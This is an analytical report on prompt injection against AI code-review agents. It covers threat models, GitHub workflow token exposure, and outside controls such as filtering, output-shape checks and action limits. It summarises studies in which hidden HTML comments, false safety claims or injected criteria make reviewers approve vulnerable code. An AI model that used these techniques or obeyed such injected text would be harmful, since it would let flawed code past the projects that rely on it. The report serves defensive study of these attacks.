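# Prompt injection in AI code review: what controls outside the model can and cannot do

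## How AI agents review code, and what controls surround them

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone places text where a language model will read it, to make the model act or judge as the attacker wants. AI code review is a natural target because the job consists of reading what other people wrote. Software projects now hand proposed changes to an AI agent, which is a language model that can use tools. The agent looks for bugs and security holes, comments on what it finds, and in some set-ups votes on whether to accept the change. On a public project, anyone with an account can propose a change. Nobody has yet shown a general-purpose model that resists every such attack, so many projects surround the model with ordinary software that restricts what it can send out and what it can do.

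### From pull request to verdict

Programmers keep a project's code in a repository and make changes on branches, parallel versions that leave the main one untouched. An outsider works in a fork, a copy of the whole repository under their own account. To offer changes to the project, a programmer opens a pull request, which *About pull requests*, from the code-hosting site GitHub, defines as a proposal to merge changes from one branch into another. Each pull request on GitHub has a page with the author's description, the discussion, automated test results and the diff, a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code. A project's maintainers can require approving reviews and passing tests before anyone may merge.

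The tests run through continuous integration (CI), the practice of automatically building and testing every change. GitHub's service for this is GitHub Actions, and a file in the repository, called a workflow, contains the instructions. As GitHub describes it, an event such as someone opening a pull request starts the workflow, which contains one or more jobs. Each job carries out its steps on a runner, a server that provides a fresh virtual machine for the run. A step can start almost any program, including an AI agent.

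An AI code review agent consists of a model and a program around it. The model works from its context window. *Context windows*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, describes this as all the text a model can refer to while it writes a response. That text includes the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), every message, the descriptions of the available tools and whatever those tools return. The window holds up to a million tokens, or fragments of words, on Anthropic's recent models. In code review, the project's rules and a stranger's code therefore end up in the same text.

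When the model needs to open a file or run a search, it makes a tool call, which is a structured request containing the tool's name and the details of the operation. The surrounding program carries out the operation, and the result goes back into the context window. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says, "The model never runs anything on its own." Controls outside the model depend on this separation between request and execution, because an ordinary program can refuse a request before anything happens. However, the project does not always control that program. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search, on its own servers, and the project usually learns of those operations only afterwards.

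In this report, a reviewer is an agent that reads a proposed change and reports on it, and a verdict is its decision on the change. People who do the same work are called human reviewers. Copilot, GitHub's reviewer, starts when someone adds it to a pull request, or automatically if the repository is configured that way. GitHub runs it in a temporary environment, behind a firewall that the project can adjust or switch off. Copilot reads the change and any instruction files in the repository, and may call tools to fetch more. It usually posts its review within 30 seconds. The review includes comments on particular lines, each marked high, medium or low severity, and an overview that states whether Copilot considers the pull request ready to approve.

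By default, GitHub files all this as a comment, which does not count towards the approvals a project requires. Since 1 September 2026, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), administrators have been able to let Copilot submit approvals that do count, and to limit them to certain file paths. The option is in public preview and is off by default. If the author pushes new commits after Copilot approves, GitHub dismisses the approval, as it would a human reviewer's.

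Anthropic's *Code Review* describes a slower and more elaborate service. Several agents read the diff and the surrounding code in parallel, each looking for a different class of fault. A further step checks the candidate findings against the code's actual behaviour, and the service then removes duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity and posts them. A review takes 20 minutes on average and costs 15 to 25 dollars. The service never approves or blocks anything itself, and its entry among the project's automated checks always has the result "neutral". However, the entry ends with a machine-readable count of findings by severity, and Anthropic explains how a project's own workflow can use that count to block a merge, which lets the model's judgement affect whether code is merged.

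### Direct and indirect injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. Simon Willison's *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022) helped popularize it with an example from Riley Goodside, who had given OpenAI's GPT-3 a passage to translate. The passage contained an instruction, which the model followed. Goodside was already experimenting with prompts that warned the model about tricks in the text. In this original, direct form, the attacker is the person who types into the application. In 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form, in which the attacker leaves text in material that a model will later process for someone else. They used it successfully against several systems, including GPT-4.

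Prompt injection in code review is nearly always indirect. The attacker puts instructions in the code, comments, file names, documentation or pull request description, rather than addressing the reviewer directly, and waits for the project to have the reviewer read them. Any part of the model's input that an outsider could have written is untrusted text. As Nakibly and Babo (2026) point out in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, this text reaches the model in the same stream of tokens as its instructions, and the model can't reliably tell the two apart.

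### Who writes, whose agent reads, and what it holds

Nakibly and Babo, who searched GitHub for hidden text addressed to AI agents, base their threat model (an account of who might attack, what they can reach and what they could gain) on who writes a text and whose agent reads it. A project's maintainers, the people who run it, write its README, the introductory page of the repository, and visitors' agents read it. An attack through the README therefore requires a maintainer willing to harm the project's own users. Anyone can write a pull request, however, and the maintainers' own agents read it, so the victim of an attack there is the project.

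Nakibly and Babo also count hidden text as an attack when it is meant to make another party's agent act against that party's interests. Under this definition, a project is configuring a tool when it tells its own agent to skip an issue, but an outsider who tells the same agent to skip a security check is attacking the project. The two instructions may be worded almost identically, so the wording alone isn't enough to identify an attack.

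The attacker in this threat model has an ordinary account and no write access to the project's repository. They control the full text of the pull request, but not the repository's settings, the system prompt or the list of people who may merge. They cannot count on the maintainers being careless, but even a careful human reviewer can miss text that an AI reviewer reads, because GitHub's pages hide parts of the raw text, such as HTML comments, while most agents receive all of it.

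How much an attacker can gain depends on what the agent can access. Many agents on GitHub have a token, a digital pass that lets a program read or change a repository. Some also have access to secrets, such as passwords for other services, or to a shell, which lets them run commands on the machine. Nakibly and Babo find that agents inside CI workflows often have all of these. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, from a foundation that publishes guidance on software security, places review bots in the same position and describes the result as a "confused deputy", a program with authority that an outsider without any can steer. OWASP also warns about systems in which agents pass work to one another, where a misled agent's output becomes the next agent's input.

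On GitHub Actions, the event chosen in the workflow file largely decides whether a run triggered by an outsider can reach secrets. According to GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target*, a run for a fork under `pull_request` gets a read-only token and no other secrets. Under `pull_request_target`, it gets the project's own token, which may allow writing, and access to the project's secrets. GitHub considers this safe by default because the run takes both its workflow and its code from the project's main branch. The setup becomes dangerous when the workflow's author configures it to run the outsider's code as well.

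GitHub advises treating such code only as data to inspect and never executing it. That distinction is clear for a conventional program but much less clear for an AI reviewer with tools, because the model takes in injected instructions by inspecting the code, and those instructions may lead to a tool call. A setting that is safe for ordinary automation can therefore be a poor one for an AI agent, even if nobody executes the stranger's code. GitHub has also set 2 December 2026 as the date for enforcing a default policy that blocks the `pull_request_target` event in public repositories without a policy of their own.

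A list of an agent's permissions should include the power to approve changes. This power is easy to overlook because it is not a password that someone could steal, but an agent with no access to secrets can still help a flawed change get into a project if its approval counts.

### Structural governance

Structural governance means controls enforced by software outside the model, which hold whether or not the model follows its instructions. The term is not settled, and "deterministic controls" and "system-level defences" also appear in the literature with much the same meaning.

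Most projects start with rules in the prompt. Copilot, Anthropic's reviewer and OpenAI's Codex all read guidance files from the repository. According to OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*, Codex follows any review guidelines it finds in a file named `AGENTS.md`. Anthropic suggests, for example, a rule that a review should list at most five minor points. Such a rule works only to the extent that the model follows it. Anthropic's check, by contrast, returns a neutral result whatever the reviewer finds.

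Prompt rules have a further weakness when they are stored in the repository. GitHub notes that Copilot reads its instruction files from the branch under review, not the branch that will receive the change. This lets a team try out new instructions before merging them, but it also lets anyone who can edit the branch change the rules for its review. OWASP therefore recommends that projects guard such files as closely as their CI configuration.

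Workflows often use the two kinds of control together. In OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK*, the prompt includes an instruction to give exact line numbers and a warning that comments with wrong ones will be rejected. The workflow also supplies a schema, a file that specifies the form of the answer. The warning helps only if the model follows it, whereas software can check the answer against the schema without relying on the model.

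Such controls do not change the model's judgement. A read-only token is useful only because it stays read-only after a successful injection. It does not make the injection less likely to succeed, and the model may still give the verdict the attacker wanted in the permitted form.

Structural governance can act before the model reads, on its output, or on its actions. Input controls remove, rewrite, mark or screen untrusted text before the model reads it. OWASP advises this for the title, description, comments and diff of every pull request. Projects can also control whether a review runs. GitHub (2026) lets them specify which people and events may start a workflow, and Anthropic's service reviews a pull request from a fork only when someone with write access to the project requests it. These rules prevent outsiders from starting a review at will, but an outsider's text still reaches the model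 once a maintainer requests the review.

An output-shape check tests whether the model's answer has a permitted form, such as a fixed set of fields and values. OpenAI's example calls for an overall verdict on the patch (correct or incorrect), a short justification and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

An action limit restricts what the agent can do, regardless of what it requests. Examples include the read-only token, Copilot's firewall, and the setting that confines its approvals to certain file paths.

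These controls are independent of the model, but they are only as strong as the way people configure them. For example, GitHub's standard step for fetching code will not, by default, fetch a fork's pull request under `pull_request_target`, but a workflow's author can turn this protection off. GitHub also says the protection does not cover untrusted code from elsewhere or code that the workflow fetches by other means.

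### A running example

In one possible setup, an AI agent reviews every pull request to a public project, including those from strangers. The agent has a read-only copy of the code and no secrets. Its answer consists of a verdict (approve, request changes or abstain), a severity from 1 to 5 and a comment of up to 500 characters. A separate program checks that the answer has this form and posts it. A merge requires two approvals, one from the agent and one from a human maintainer.

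The project is invented, but its parts resemble those in real use. GitHub lets an AI approval count, the reviewer in OpenAI's guide answers in fixed fields, and a `pull_request` run for a fork gets a read-only token and no other secrets. The example is more restricted than many real set-ups, because its reviewer can do little except read and answer. Copilot, by contrast, has a web browser tool by default, and its settings let a project open the firewall. In the example, a contributor unknown to the project writes the code, its comments, the file names and the description, and the reviewer reads all of them before choosing one of its three verdicts.

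## Why text in reviewed code can change the model's judgement

The argument that outside controls cannot stop prompt injection has three premises. First, the model must read the code to judge it. Second, the project's instructions and the stranger's code reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Third, training has taught the model to treat the two differently, but no mechanism forces it to. If all this is true, text in the stranger's code can alter the verdict while the model is reading, and a control that acts only afterwards cannot rule that out. The premises fit the AI reviewers now in use, though each needs some qualification.

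### The reviewer has to read what it judges

A reviewer has to interpret a pull request because its verdict is supposed to depend on the contents, whereas a mail server can deliver a message without interpreting it. A reviewer that gave every change the same verdict would be immune to injection, but its reviews would be useless.

A project could remove comments before the model reads the code, since they have no effect on how most programs run. Some of an untrusted contributor's words would remain, because programmers also choose the names of variables, functions and files. Removing comments also discards useful information. For example, a comment describing a check that the code never performs is a useful clue to a bug. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a classification of indirect injections, points out that untrusted sources may hold information the task requires, so blocking all their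 influence can make the work worse. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026), which deals with the theoretical limits of filters on model output, adds that people use language models partly to find things that nobody specified in advance, and that restricting what may influence a model can limit what it finds.

Comments can help a model only slightly. Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, gave five commercial models 100 short programs, each with one known vulnerability. Accurate comments, which included explicit warnings about the vulnerability, raised detection by one to three percentage points in four of the models and barely changed it in the fifth. But the models already found 89% to 96% of the vulnerabilities without comments, and a program of 15 to 60 lines contains most of what a reviewer needs. Comments probably matter more in a large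 project, where the reason for a line may be in another file.

### One sequence of tokens

An application typically joins its own prompt and the outside data into one string before it calls the model. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes this as F(p || d), where F is the model, p is the prompt, d is the data and || joins the two strings. In its example, p asks an agent to fix the problems in a bug report, and d is the report. Joining the strings does not stop the report's author from putting instructions into d.

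The model then converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. As Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, point out, standard models use the same conversion for both parts, so a given token starts out as the same vector whether the project or a stranger wrote it. The layers that follow combine information from different positions in the text through attention, which is a weighted sum. Pant and colleagues split the sum in two. In simplified form:

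h = Σ (j in T) aⱼvⱼ + Σ (j in U) aⱼvⱼ

Here h is the result at a position that affects the model's answer, vⱼ carries the information from position j, and aⱼ is that position's weight. T contains the positions of the trusted instructions and U those of the untrusted text. Untrusted text enters the computation if any weight in the second sum is above zero. In a code review some of those weights have to be, or the code would have no effect on the verdict.

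Chat models do label each part of the sequence with role tags, which mark it as, for example, system instructions, a user's message or the output of a tool, but these tags are themselves tokens in the sequence. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes giving every token two possible vectors, one for use in instructions and a rotated one for use in data. Developers can add this to an existing model without repeating its initial training, and the altered models separated instructions from data better even without special safety training. The single shared representation is therefore a design choice. However, a distinct vector only makes it easier for the model to disregard an injection, and whether the model does so still depends on what it has learned.

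### A learned separation, and why SQL is different

Programmers have dealt with a similar problem before, called SQL injection. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A carelessly written website may build a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, and if the visitor types a fragment of SQL, the database may run it. Parameterised queries reliably prevent this. The program sends the database a command with an empty slot, and the database works out the command's structure before the visitor's text goes into the slot. The database can then treat the text only as a value, whatever it contains.

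In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous. A database processes commands and values differently, while a language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. Filters, special training and markings around data all try to add this distinction to a technology that lacks it. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a variation on "confused deputy", the term OWASP applies to review bots. In his view, developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but with a language model they can only reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests, it may be a poor use for a language model. The technology is young, and he says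 only that there is "a good chance" that no complete remedy will come.

The comparison also fails because a reviewer has to consult a stranger's text to reach a verdict, whereas a database running a parameterised query never has to consult the visitor's text to decide what kind of operation to perform. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a mature solution as one in which a model can read untrusted content for information, but that content cannot change its goals, permissions or tool policies. Such a model would be a great improvement, but it could still approve a dangerous change because the information it read might be false.

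Measurements support the claim that today's separation of instructions from data is learned. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) defined a formal measure of this separation, and every model they tested scored poorly. Changing the prompt or training the models further either helped little or made them less useful. Those models are now old, but Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied newer ones in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They wrapped the same passages of web text in five different role tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. The passages were identical, so the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags.

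Ye and colleagues then ran the classifier on a conversation about gardening. With correct tags, it gave passages from the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The average was 83% without tags and 85% with the whole conversation inside a user tag, so the style of the passages evidently mattered more than the tags. The same kind of measurement also predicted how often attacks succeeded. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier measured the least confusion about roles to 70% where it measured the most. The classifier needs access to a model's internals, so it cannot test the closed models behind many commercial reviewers.

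Pant and colleagues make the stronger claim that models of this type cannot guarantee separation at all. Part of their proof concerns how well anything could tell from an internal representation whether it came from trusted or untrusted text. With equal numbers of each, the lowest possible error rate is

P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two groups of representations look exactly alike and 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.98, for example, even a perfect classifier would be wrong 1% of the time. For single tokens the overlap is obvious, since the word "should" has the same vector wherever it comes from. The verdict, however, depends on later representations that also reflect the context, and for these Pant and colleagues assume an overlap rather than prove it. They add that training on a finite number of examples cannot certify correct behaviour on the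 endless ways of encoding the same content.

The result gives reason to doubt guarantees, but it does not estimate how often a model will fail. Pant and colleagues also exempt systems that keep the two kinds of text in separate encoders, systems that block attention between them, and systems in which software outside the model authorises actions. The last exemption covers much of structural governance, but it applies only to permissions. Outside software does not need to understand the code to decide whether an agent may write to a repository, but it would have to review the code to decide whether that code is safe.

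### An order, a false claim and a true one

The difference between instructions and information is easiest to see on a single piece of code. Suppose a contributor submits this Python function:

```python
def find_account(db, name):
    query = "SELECT * FROM accounts WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
    return db.execute(query)
```

The function pastes `name` into a database command, which is the mistake that parameterised queries prevent. How serious this is depends on where `name` comes from. If visitors to a website can type it, they may be able to read the whole database. If every caller takes `name` from a fixed list, the function is clumsy but currently harmless.

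Now suppose the contributor adds a comment that orders automated reviewers to approve the change. The comment is irrelevant to the function. A model that separated instructions from data perfectly would not obey it, and might report it as suspicious.

Suppose instead that the comment gives no order but falsely states that all names come from a fixed list, when they come from a web form. A reviewer that accepts this is still doing its assigned job, but with false information. Perfect separation of instructions and data would not help, because the reviewer has correctly treated the comment as data.

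The same comment could also appear above the same function in a project where all names really do come from a fixed list. A reviewer that takes it into account there reaches a better verdict and spares the maintainers a false alarm. Only the code in other files differs between the two projects, so a filter that reads just the comment cannot distinguish the false comment from the true one. A reviewer with access to the repository can use the comment as a lead, check where the names come from, and base its verdict on the code.

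False claims get past some defences more easily than orders do. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) describes 90 test cases in which an agent carries out an ordinary task while someone involved in it tries to distort the result. In 31 of them, the agent maintains an open-source repository and the attacker is an outside contributor. For each case, the researchers wrote several attacks aimed at the same harmful outcome. Some pressed the agent to pursue that outcome directly, while others misinformed it about matters such as the rules, the available actions or the current state. A defence that detects and removes injections reduced the success rate of direct attacks to 2.4%, but attacks that misrepresented what the agent had observed still succeeded 9.5% of the time, and false claims about the current state 12.1%. Testing this defence only on direct orders would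 therefore have overstated its effectiveness against false claims about the current state.

### A test for improper influence

Since a reviewer should take some of a stranger's text into account, the mere fact of influence doesn't show that anything has gone wrong. A workable test is that influence is improper when the verdict changes although only text irrelevant to the program's behaviour has changed. Because models can answer the same question differently on different occasions, the comparison should be between probabilities. Let c be the program and t and t′ two versions of the irrelevant text. Improper influence is present if

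P(verdict | c, t) ≠ P(verdict | c, t′)

The test applies equally to an order to approve and a false assurance of safety, because it doesn't depend on the text's grammar or its author's motives. It is easy to run when the two versions differ only in ordinary comments, since the program then behaves the same in both.

Pant and colleagues define a similar property, semantic-faithful control. It requires that decisions such as refusing a request or authorising a tool stay the same when untrusted input changes in form but not in meaning. A disguised order that changes such a decision would violate this property, but a false claim about safety might not, because it adds meaning and the property allows decisions to depend on meaning. The test used here is stricter about such false claims.

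Deciding which text is irrelevant is hardest when a comment is true. A correct comment about where `name` comes from doesn't change the program, but it can rightly change the verdict. Text is therefore irrelevant only if it neither changes the program nor gives true information about how the program behaves. A researcher who wrote the sample knows which comments are true, but a maintainer reviewing a stranger's pull request usually has to find out as part of the review.

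Some build tools and code checkers take instructions from comments, and a comment may tell a security scanner to skip a line. Some frameworks use file names to decide which files to load. If a program sends prompts to another AI model, the wording of those prompts is part of the program's behaviour. Experimenters can avoid such cases, but a reviewer in live use will encounter them.

A verdict may also cover more than behaviour, because projects ask reviewers to check whether the documentation is accurate and whether the change matches its description. If someone adds a false comment to sound code, "request changes" is a reasonable response, even though the program behaves as before. The test therefore works better for a narrow question, such as whether the code contains a vulnerability, than for whether to approve the change.

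Zhang and colleagues instead define an injection as content that tries to influence a decision its source has no authority to make. A false statement on a matter the source does have authority over is misinformation. For example, a contributor has the authority to say why they wrote `find_account`, but not to settle whether it is safe. This definition handles pull request descriptions better than a test based on behaviour, because it lets the contributor's stated purpose count. However, someone has to specify which source has authority over each decision. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, the user's request always names the source that settles the matter. Even so, two annotators who independently checked the proposed cases agreed least often on this condition, in 84.7% of cases, compared with 92.8% and 98.2% for the other two conditions. Real projects rarely write such rules down, so disagreement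 there would probably be greater.

### False criteria for an unchanged task

In *Reasoning Hijacking* (January 2026), Liu, Tang and Tung tested attacks in which injected text leaves the model's task unchanged but interferes with how the model performs it. They contrast this with goal hijacking, in which the attacker replaces the task. An attack counts as reasoning hijacking if the original instruction stays the same, no injected text directly commands an answer or a new task, and the model's answer still changes. For example, an attacker might give a spam filter a false rule about what counts as spam, so that it still sorts the mail but by the wrong standard.

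Liu and colleagues had five open-weight models, from the Qwen, Mistral, Gemma and GPT-OSS families, identify spam among 1,000 emails, toxic posts among 1,000 comments, and negative opinions among 2,000 film reviews. Their attack success rate was the share of originally correct answers that an attack turned into wrong ones. Besides undefended models, they tested three defences that add wording to the prompt and two, StruQ and SecAlign, that train a model to follow only legitimate instructions.

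Adding defences to the prompt did little against the false criteria. On Gemma-3-27B, the main version of the attack succeeded more than 93% of the time on every task, with or without them. By contrast, one of these defences cut the success rate of a goal-hijacking attack on film reviews from 100% to 1.6%. Training helped more. The false criteria succeeded in 47% to 59% of cases with StruQ, depending on the task, and with SecAlign in 15% of cases for toxic comments, 23% for film reviews and 55% for spam. Most goal-hijacking attacks did much worse against these trained defences, although the strongest of them reached 84.8% on spam under SecAlign. Defences can therefore still fail against orders as well as false reasoning.

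Liu and colleagues also checked whether the models kept to their task. They added four harmless requirements to the spam filter's instructions, such as a particular output format. Under the reasoning attack, Gemma met three of them 98% of the time and the fourth 76% of the time, close to its results without an attack. Under the goal-hijacking attacks, it met each one at most half the time. An output-shape check would accept the answers given under the reasoning attack, because they follow the required format but contain the wrong label.

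The attack was less subtle than its definition suggests, because the injected text contained a worked argument for the wrong answer as well as the false criteria. Without that argument, the success rate fell to between 33% and 67%. None of the tasks involved code, and the attacker tailored the text to each item. Liu and colleagues caution that the findings may not carry over to agents that work in several steps, as many AI code reviewers do. The experiments do show that a model can follow its instructions and still judge by an attacker's criteria.

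### The framing experiment

In *When AI Agrees Too Much*, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied how such suggestions affect judgements about code. They used 247 files with known vulnerabilities and 250 patched files from open-source projects, in PHP, JavaScript and C. The vulnerabilities included SQL injection, cross-site scripting (a similar flaw in web pages), and errors in which a C program reads or writes memory out of bounds. The files were far longer than Thornton's samples, with a median of 707 lines, but the median patch changed only five.

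Six models judged each of 497 files under five framings, for a total of 14,910 queries. One framing was neutral, two suggested that the code might be vulnerable or stated that it was, and two suggested or stated that it was safe. The task and output format stayed the same. The table compares the neutral framing with the strong claim of safety. Its figures for patched files are derived from the paper's accuracy rates by subtraction.

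| Model | Vulnerable files flagged, neutral | Vulnerable files flagged, "safe" claim | Patched files flagged, neutral | Patched files flagged, "safe" claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 96.8% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 79.4% | 92.8% | 66.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 95.2% | 49.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% | 68.4% | 5.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 75.5% | 95.7% | 54.9% |
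| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.8% | 88.0% | 71.2% |

The claim that the code was safe had a large effect on most models. GPT-4o-mini went from flagging nearly every vulnerable file to flagging nine. Opus 4.5's detection rate fell by only 6.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. A weaker suggestion of safety sharply reduced detection in GPT-4o-mini and Haiku but changed it by less than two percentage points in each of the other models.

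Under the neutral framing, GPT-4o-mini flagged 97.2% of the vulnerable files but also 96.8% of the patched ones, so it hardly distinguished between them. The claim that the code was safe changed its usual answer from yes to no, but there was little accurate detection to lose. In all six models, the gap between the rates for vulnerable and patched files was wider under the false reassurance. For Opus 4.5, it grew from 7.7 to 17.6 percentage points. The framing made the models less likely to flag files of either kind, which is dangerous when the code is vulnerable but also removes many unnecessary warnings.

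Alexopoulos and colleagues checked a sample of 240 alarms on patched files and found that 181 were false, while the rest pointed to other real bugs. They also examined the reasons the models gave for flagging vulnerable files under the neutral framing. The share of reasons that concerned something other than the known vulnerability ranged from 46% for Opus 4.5 to 71% for Haiku. A model could therefore be credited with a detection without having found that vulnerability.

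The framing was part of the prompt, which an outsider does not normally control. There is some reason to trust the person who sets the task, so accepting the claim from the prompt is a lesser fault than accepting it from a stranger's comment. Newer models have since replaced all six that were tested. The experiment still shows that a statement about code can shift a model's verdict on the same code, and that the size of the shift differs greatly between models. A later part of the study found that misleading text attached to a code change could lead two widely used review tools to accept known vulnerabilities, and that removing the text usually restored detection.

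### False comments on identical code

Thornton put the claims in code comments, which a stranger could write. He prepared versions of the 100 programs without comments and with accurate comments, neutral comments, misleading comments, or comments designed to suppress detection. The executable code stayed the same. He compared the versions without comments to those with suppressing comments on eight models, three of them with open weights.

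The comments had no statistically significant effect on any of the eight models. Detection fell from 95.0% to 94.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 93.0% to 91.9% for GPT-5.2. It fell most for Perplexity's Sonar Pro, by about four points, and rose by four for DeepSeek Chat. Thornton also tried more elaborate deceptions on 30 of the programs, but they worked no better than simple ones. He suggests that models have seen so much code with inaccurate comments in training that they check comments against the code, and that familiar vulnerabilities are easy to recognise regardless of the comments. He did not test these explanations.

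This is good but not conclusive evidence against the idea that any false comment will fool a reviewer, because the averages don't show changes in both directions. With the comments, Llama 3.3 70B newly missed 12 vulnerabilities and newly found 11, so almost a quarter of the results changed while the detection rate fell by one point. Thornton ran each combination only once, so some of these changes may be random variation. Others may be improper influence in the sense of the test above, and repeated runs would be needed to tell the two apart.

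Thornton also did not measure how often the models raised false alarms about sound code. He wrote the samples himself and prepared the comments in advance, without adjusting them to a particular model. He contrasts his findings with CodeCrash, a study in which misleading comments and names reduced models' performance in reasoning about code by 23.2% on average. The results may differ because misleading text affects models less when they are recognising a known type of vulnerability than when they are working out what an unfamiliar program does.

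Attackers already write comments to AI that falsely present their code as safe. The internet company Cloudflare found scripts with such comments on its own platform in March 2026. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports tests of similar comments on seven unnamed models, using 100 scripts that the company knew to be malicious or abusive. In the most susceptible model, detection fell from 90% to 67%. The effect depended on the model and on how much of the file the comments took up, and heavy use tended to make models more suspicious. The comments had more effect than in Thornton's tests, possibly because Cloudflare's scripts were often far larger, or because its models had to judge whether a script was abusive, which is less clear-cut than finding a known bug.

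### What a later control has to work with

An output-shape check runs after the model has reached its verdict. In the invented project with one AI and one human approval, the AI's "approve" looks the same whether it resulted from a proper examination of the code or from a false comment.

Controls on actions have the same difficulty when the harmful action is also the expected one. Zhang and colleagues tested a defence that enforces a policy on the agent's tool calls. Attacks succeeded 15.4% of the time with it and 17.0% without any defence. Most of them used a tool that the task required and changed only a value, such as an amount of money or a level of access. An AI reviewer is expected to submit a verdict, and that verdict is the value an attacker wants to change.

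A later control could examine the code independently. If a conventional scanner finds the flaw in `find_account`, it can block the merge despite the reviewer's approval. This limits the effect of the misleading text but does not stop it from influencing the reviewer. A second AI model might also help, but if it reads the same text, it could be misled too. A project could also repeat the review without the comments and compare the verdicts. The comparison can reveal an influence that neither verdict shows alone, but it changes what the model reads, so it is partly an input control.

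Another option is to monitor the model while it reads. Liu and colleagues found that models under their attack attended measurably less to the original instruction, even though they kept to the task. These measurements still distinguished attacked inputs from clean ones, so they are a useful warning sign. However, they require access to the model's internals, and a statistical signal will miss some attacks.

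Intervening before the model reads the text avoids acting too late, but it does not guarantee safety either. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves that a defence which rewrites prompts before the model receives them cannot make every output safe if it treats similar prompts similarly and leaves all safe prompts unchanged, because at least one borderline prompt will pass through unaltered. The proof does not cover defences that may reject a prompt outright or that also alter safe prompts. A project can therefore avoid the proof's conditions by accepting that some honest contributions will reach the reviewer incomplete or not at all.

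## Removing or marking untrusted text before the model reads it

Removing untrusted text before the model reads it is the only input control that can rule out the text's influence on the model. Marking the text or screening it with a classifier makes an injection less likely to work, but it can still succeed. Code review can't remove all untrusted text, because the model has to read the code itself.

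### Text that GitHub does not display

The simplest input control removes text that an agent receives but a human reader does not see. Nakibly and Babo searched for four ways of hiding such text: HTML comments, invisible Unicode characters that can encode a message, formulas coloured to match the background, and style rules that hide part of a page (although GitHub removes these rules). HTML comments matter most in practice, because 105 of the 107 repositories whose READMEs contained hidden text for AI agents used them.

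A filter for these comments deletes HTML comments from the raw description, except in code blocks, which GitHub displays in full, and passes the rest to the model. If the filter interprets the page exactly as GitHub does, nothing in an HTML comment reaches the model. In a replay of the attacks that Nakibly and Babo found, this was enough to stop the model from following the injected instructions. However, an attacker can put the same words in visible text, which the filter doesn't remove.

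Invisible Unicode characters are harder to remove safely because Persian and Arabic spelling uses one of them, and some emoji and flags depend on others. Nakibly and Babo decoded 1,797 README passages containing invisible characters and found almost all of them legitimate.

Stripping HTML comments can also disrupt projects that use them to pass notes to their own agents. In issues, pull requests and comments, Nakibly and Babo confirmed 2,281 cases of hidden text meant for AI. Only 43 were attacks, while 1,519 came from projects coordinating their own agents. Another 374 steered what an agent wrote, and about 40% of those set things like the language or tone of a team's AI reviewer.

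Nakibly and Babo therefore recommend filtering by author, so that a project removes hidden text from outsiders but keeps it from its own members and bots. However, when someone opens a pull request, GitHub copies the project's template into the description, including any hidden notes. A filter based only on the author would delete these notes from every outsider's pull request. Of the 13,141 items that the researchers' classifiers had kept as relevant, 60% consisted entirely of template text. The filter could exempt text that matches the template exactly, but a looser match would let an attacker change the wording.

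### Withholding descriptions, commit messages and comments

A project can also withhold whole fields from the model, whether or not people can see them. Alexopoulos and colleagues tested this with 33 known vulnerabilities from 20 open-source projects. They put each vulnerability back into the code through a pull request and argued in the accompanying text that the change was safe. Claude Code (Anthropic's general coding agent) and CodeRabbit (a specialised review service) accepted 32 of the 33 changes between them.

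For each accepted change, the researchers first emptied the pull request description and repeated the review. If the reviewer still did not reject the change, they also withheld the code comments and the commit message, which is the author's note on a saved set of changes. They then tested those two fields separately. The table shows how many changes each reviewer failed to reject.

| Text withheld from the reviewer | Claude Code (of 17) | CodeRabbit (of 16) |
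|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 15 |
| Description | 5 | 11 |
| Description and commit message | 1 | 4 |
| Description and code comments | 1 | 4 |
| All three | 1 | 3 |
| Original test with no persuasive text | 1 | 3 |

Emptying the description restored detection in 16 of the 32 cases, and withholding all three fields restored it in 12 more. The persuasive text did not cause the remaining four misses, because the reviewers had also accepted those changes when the text merely named the changed files. One of the four vulnerabilities affected only configurations that the project did not recommend, and the other three were missed because of a fault in CodeRabbit.

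Partial redaction was less reliable. One change still got past CodeRabbit when only the code comments remained, and another did when only the commit message remained.

The result is encouraging, but the researchers tested redaction only on texts the attacker had written for a reviewer that would see them. An attacker who knew about the redaction could move the argument into the names or strings in the code. The redaction test also included no honest pull requests, so it does not show how often removing the text would make a review worse.

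Withholding a field is certain to work only if the agent cannot get it elsewhere. Commit messages, for example, are part of a repository's history, which many review agents can search with their tools. The filter therefore has to cover tool output as well as the initial prompt.

Removing the description also removes information about what the contributor intended. A reviewer can still see that `find_account` pastes a name into a database command, but it can't check whether the change does what the contributor says it does. A project could base the security verdict on the code alone and have a separate review compare the code with its description.

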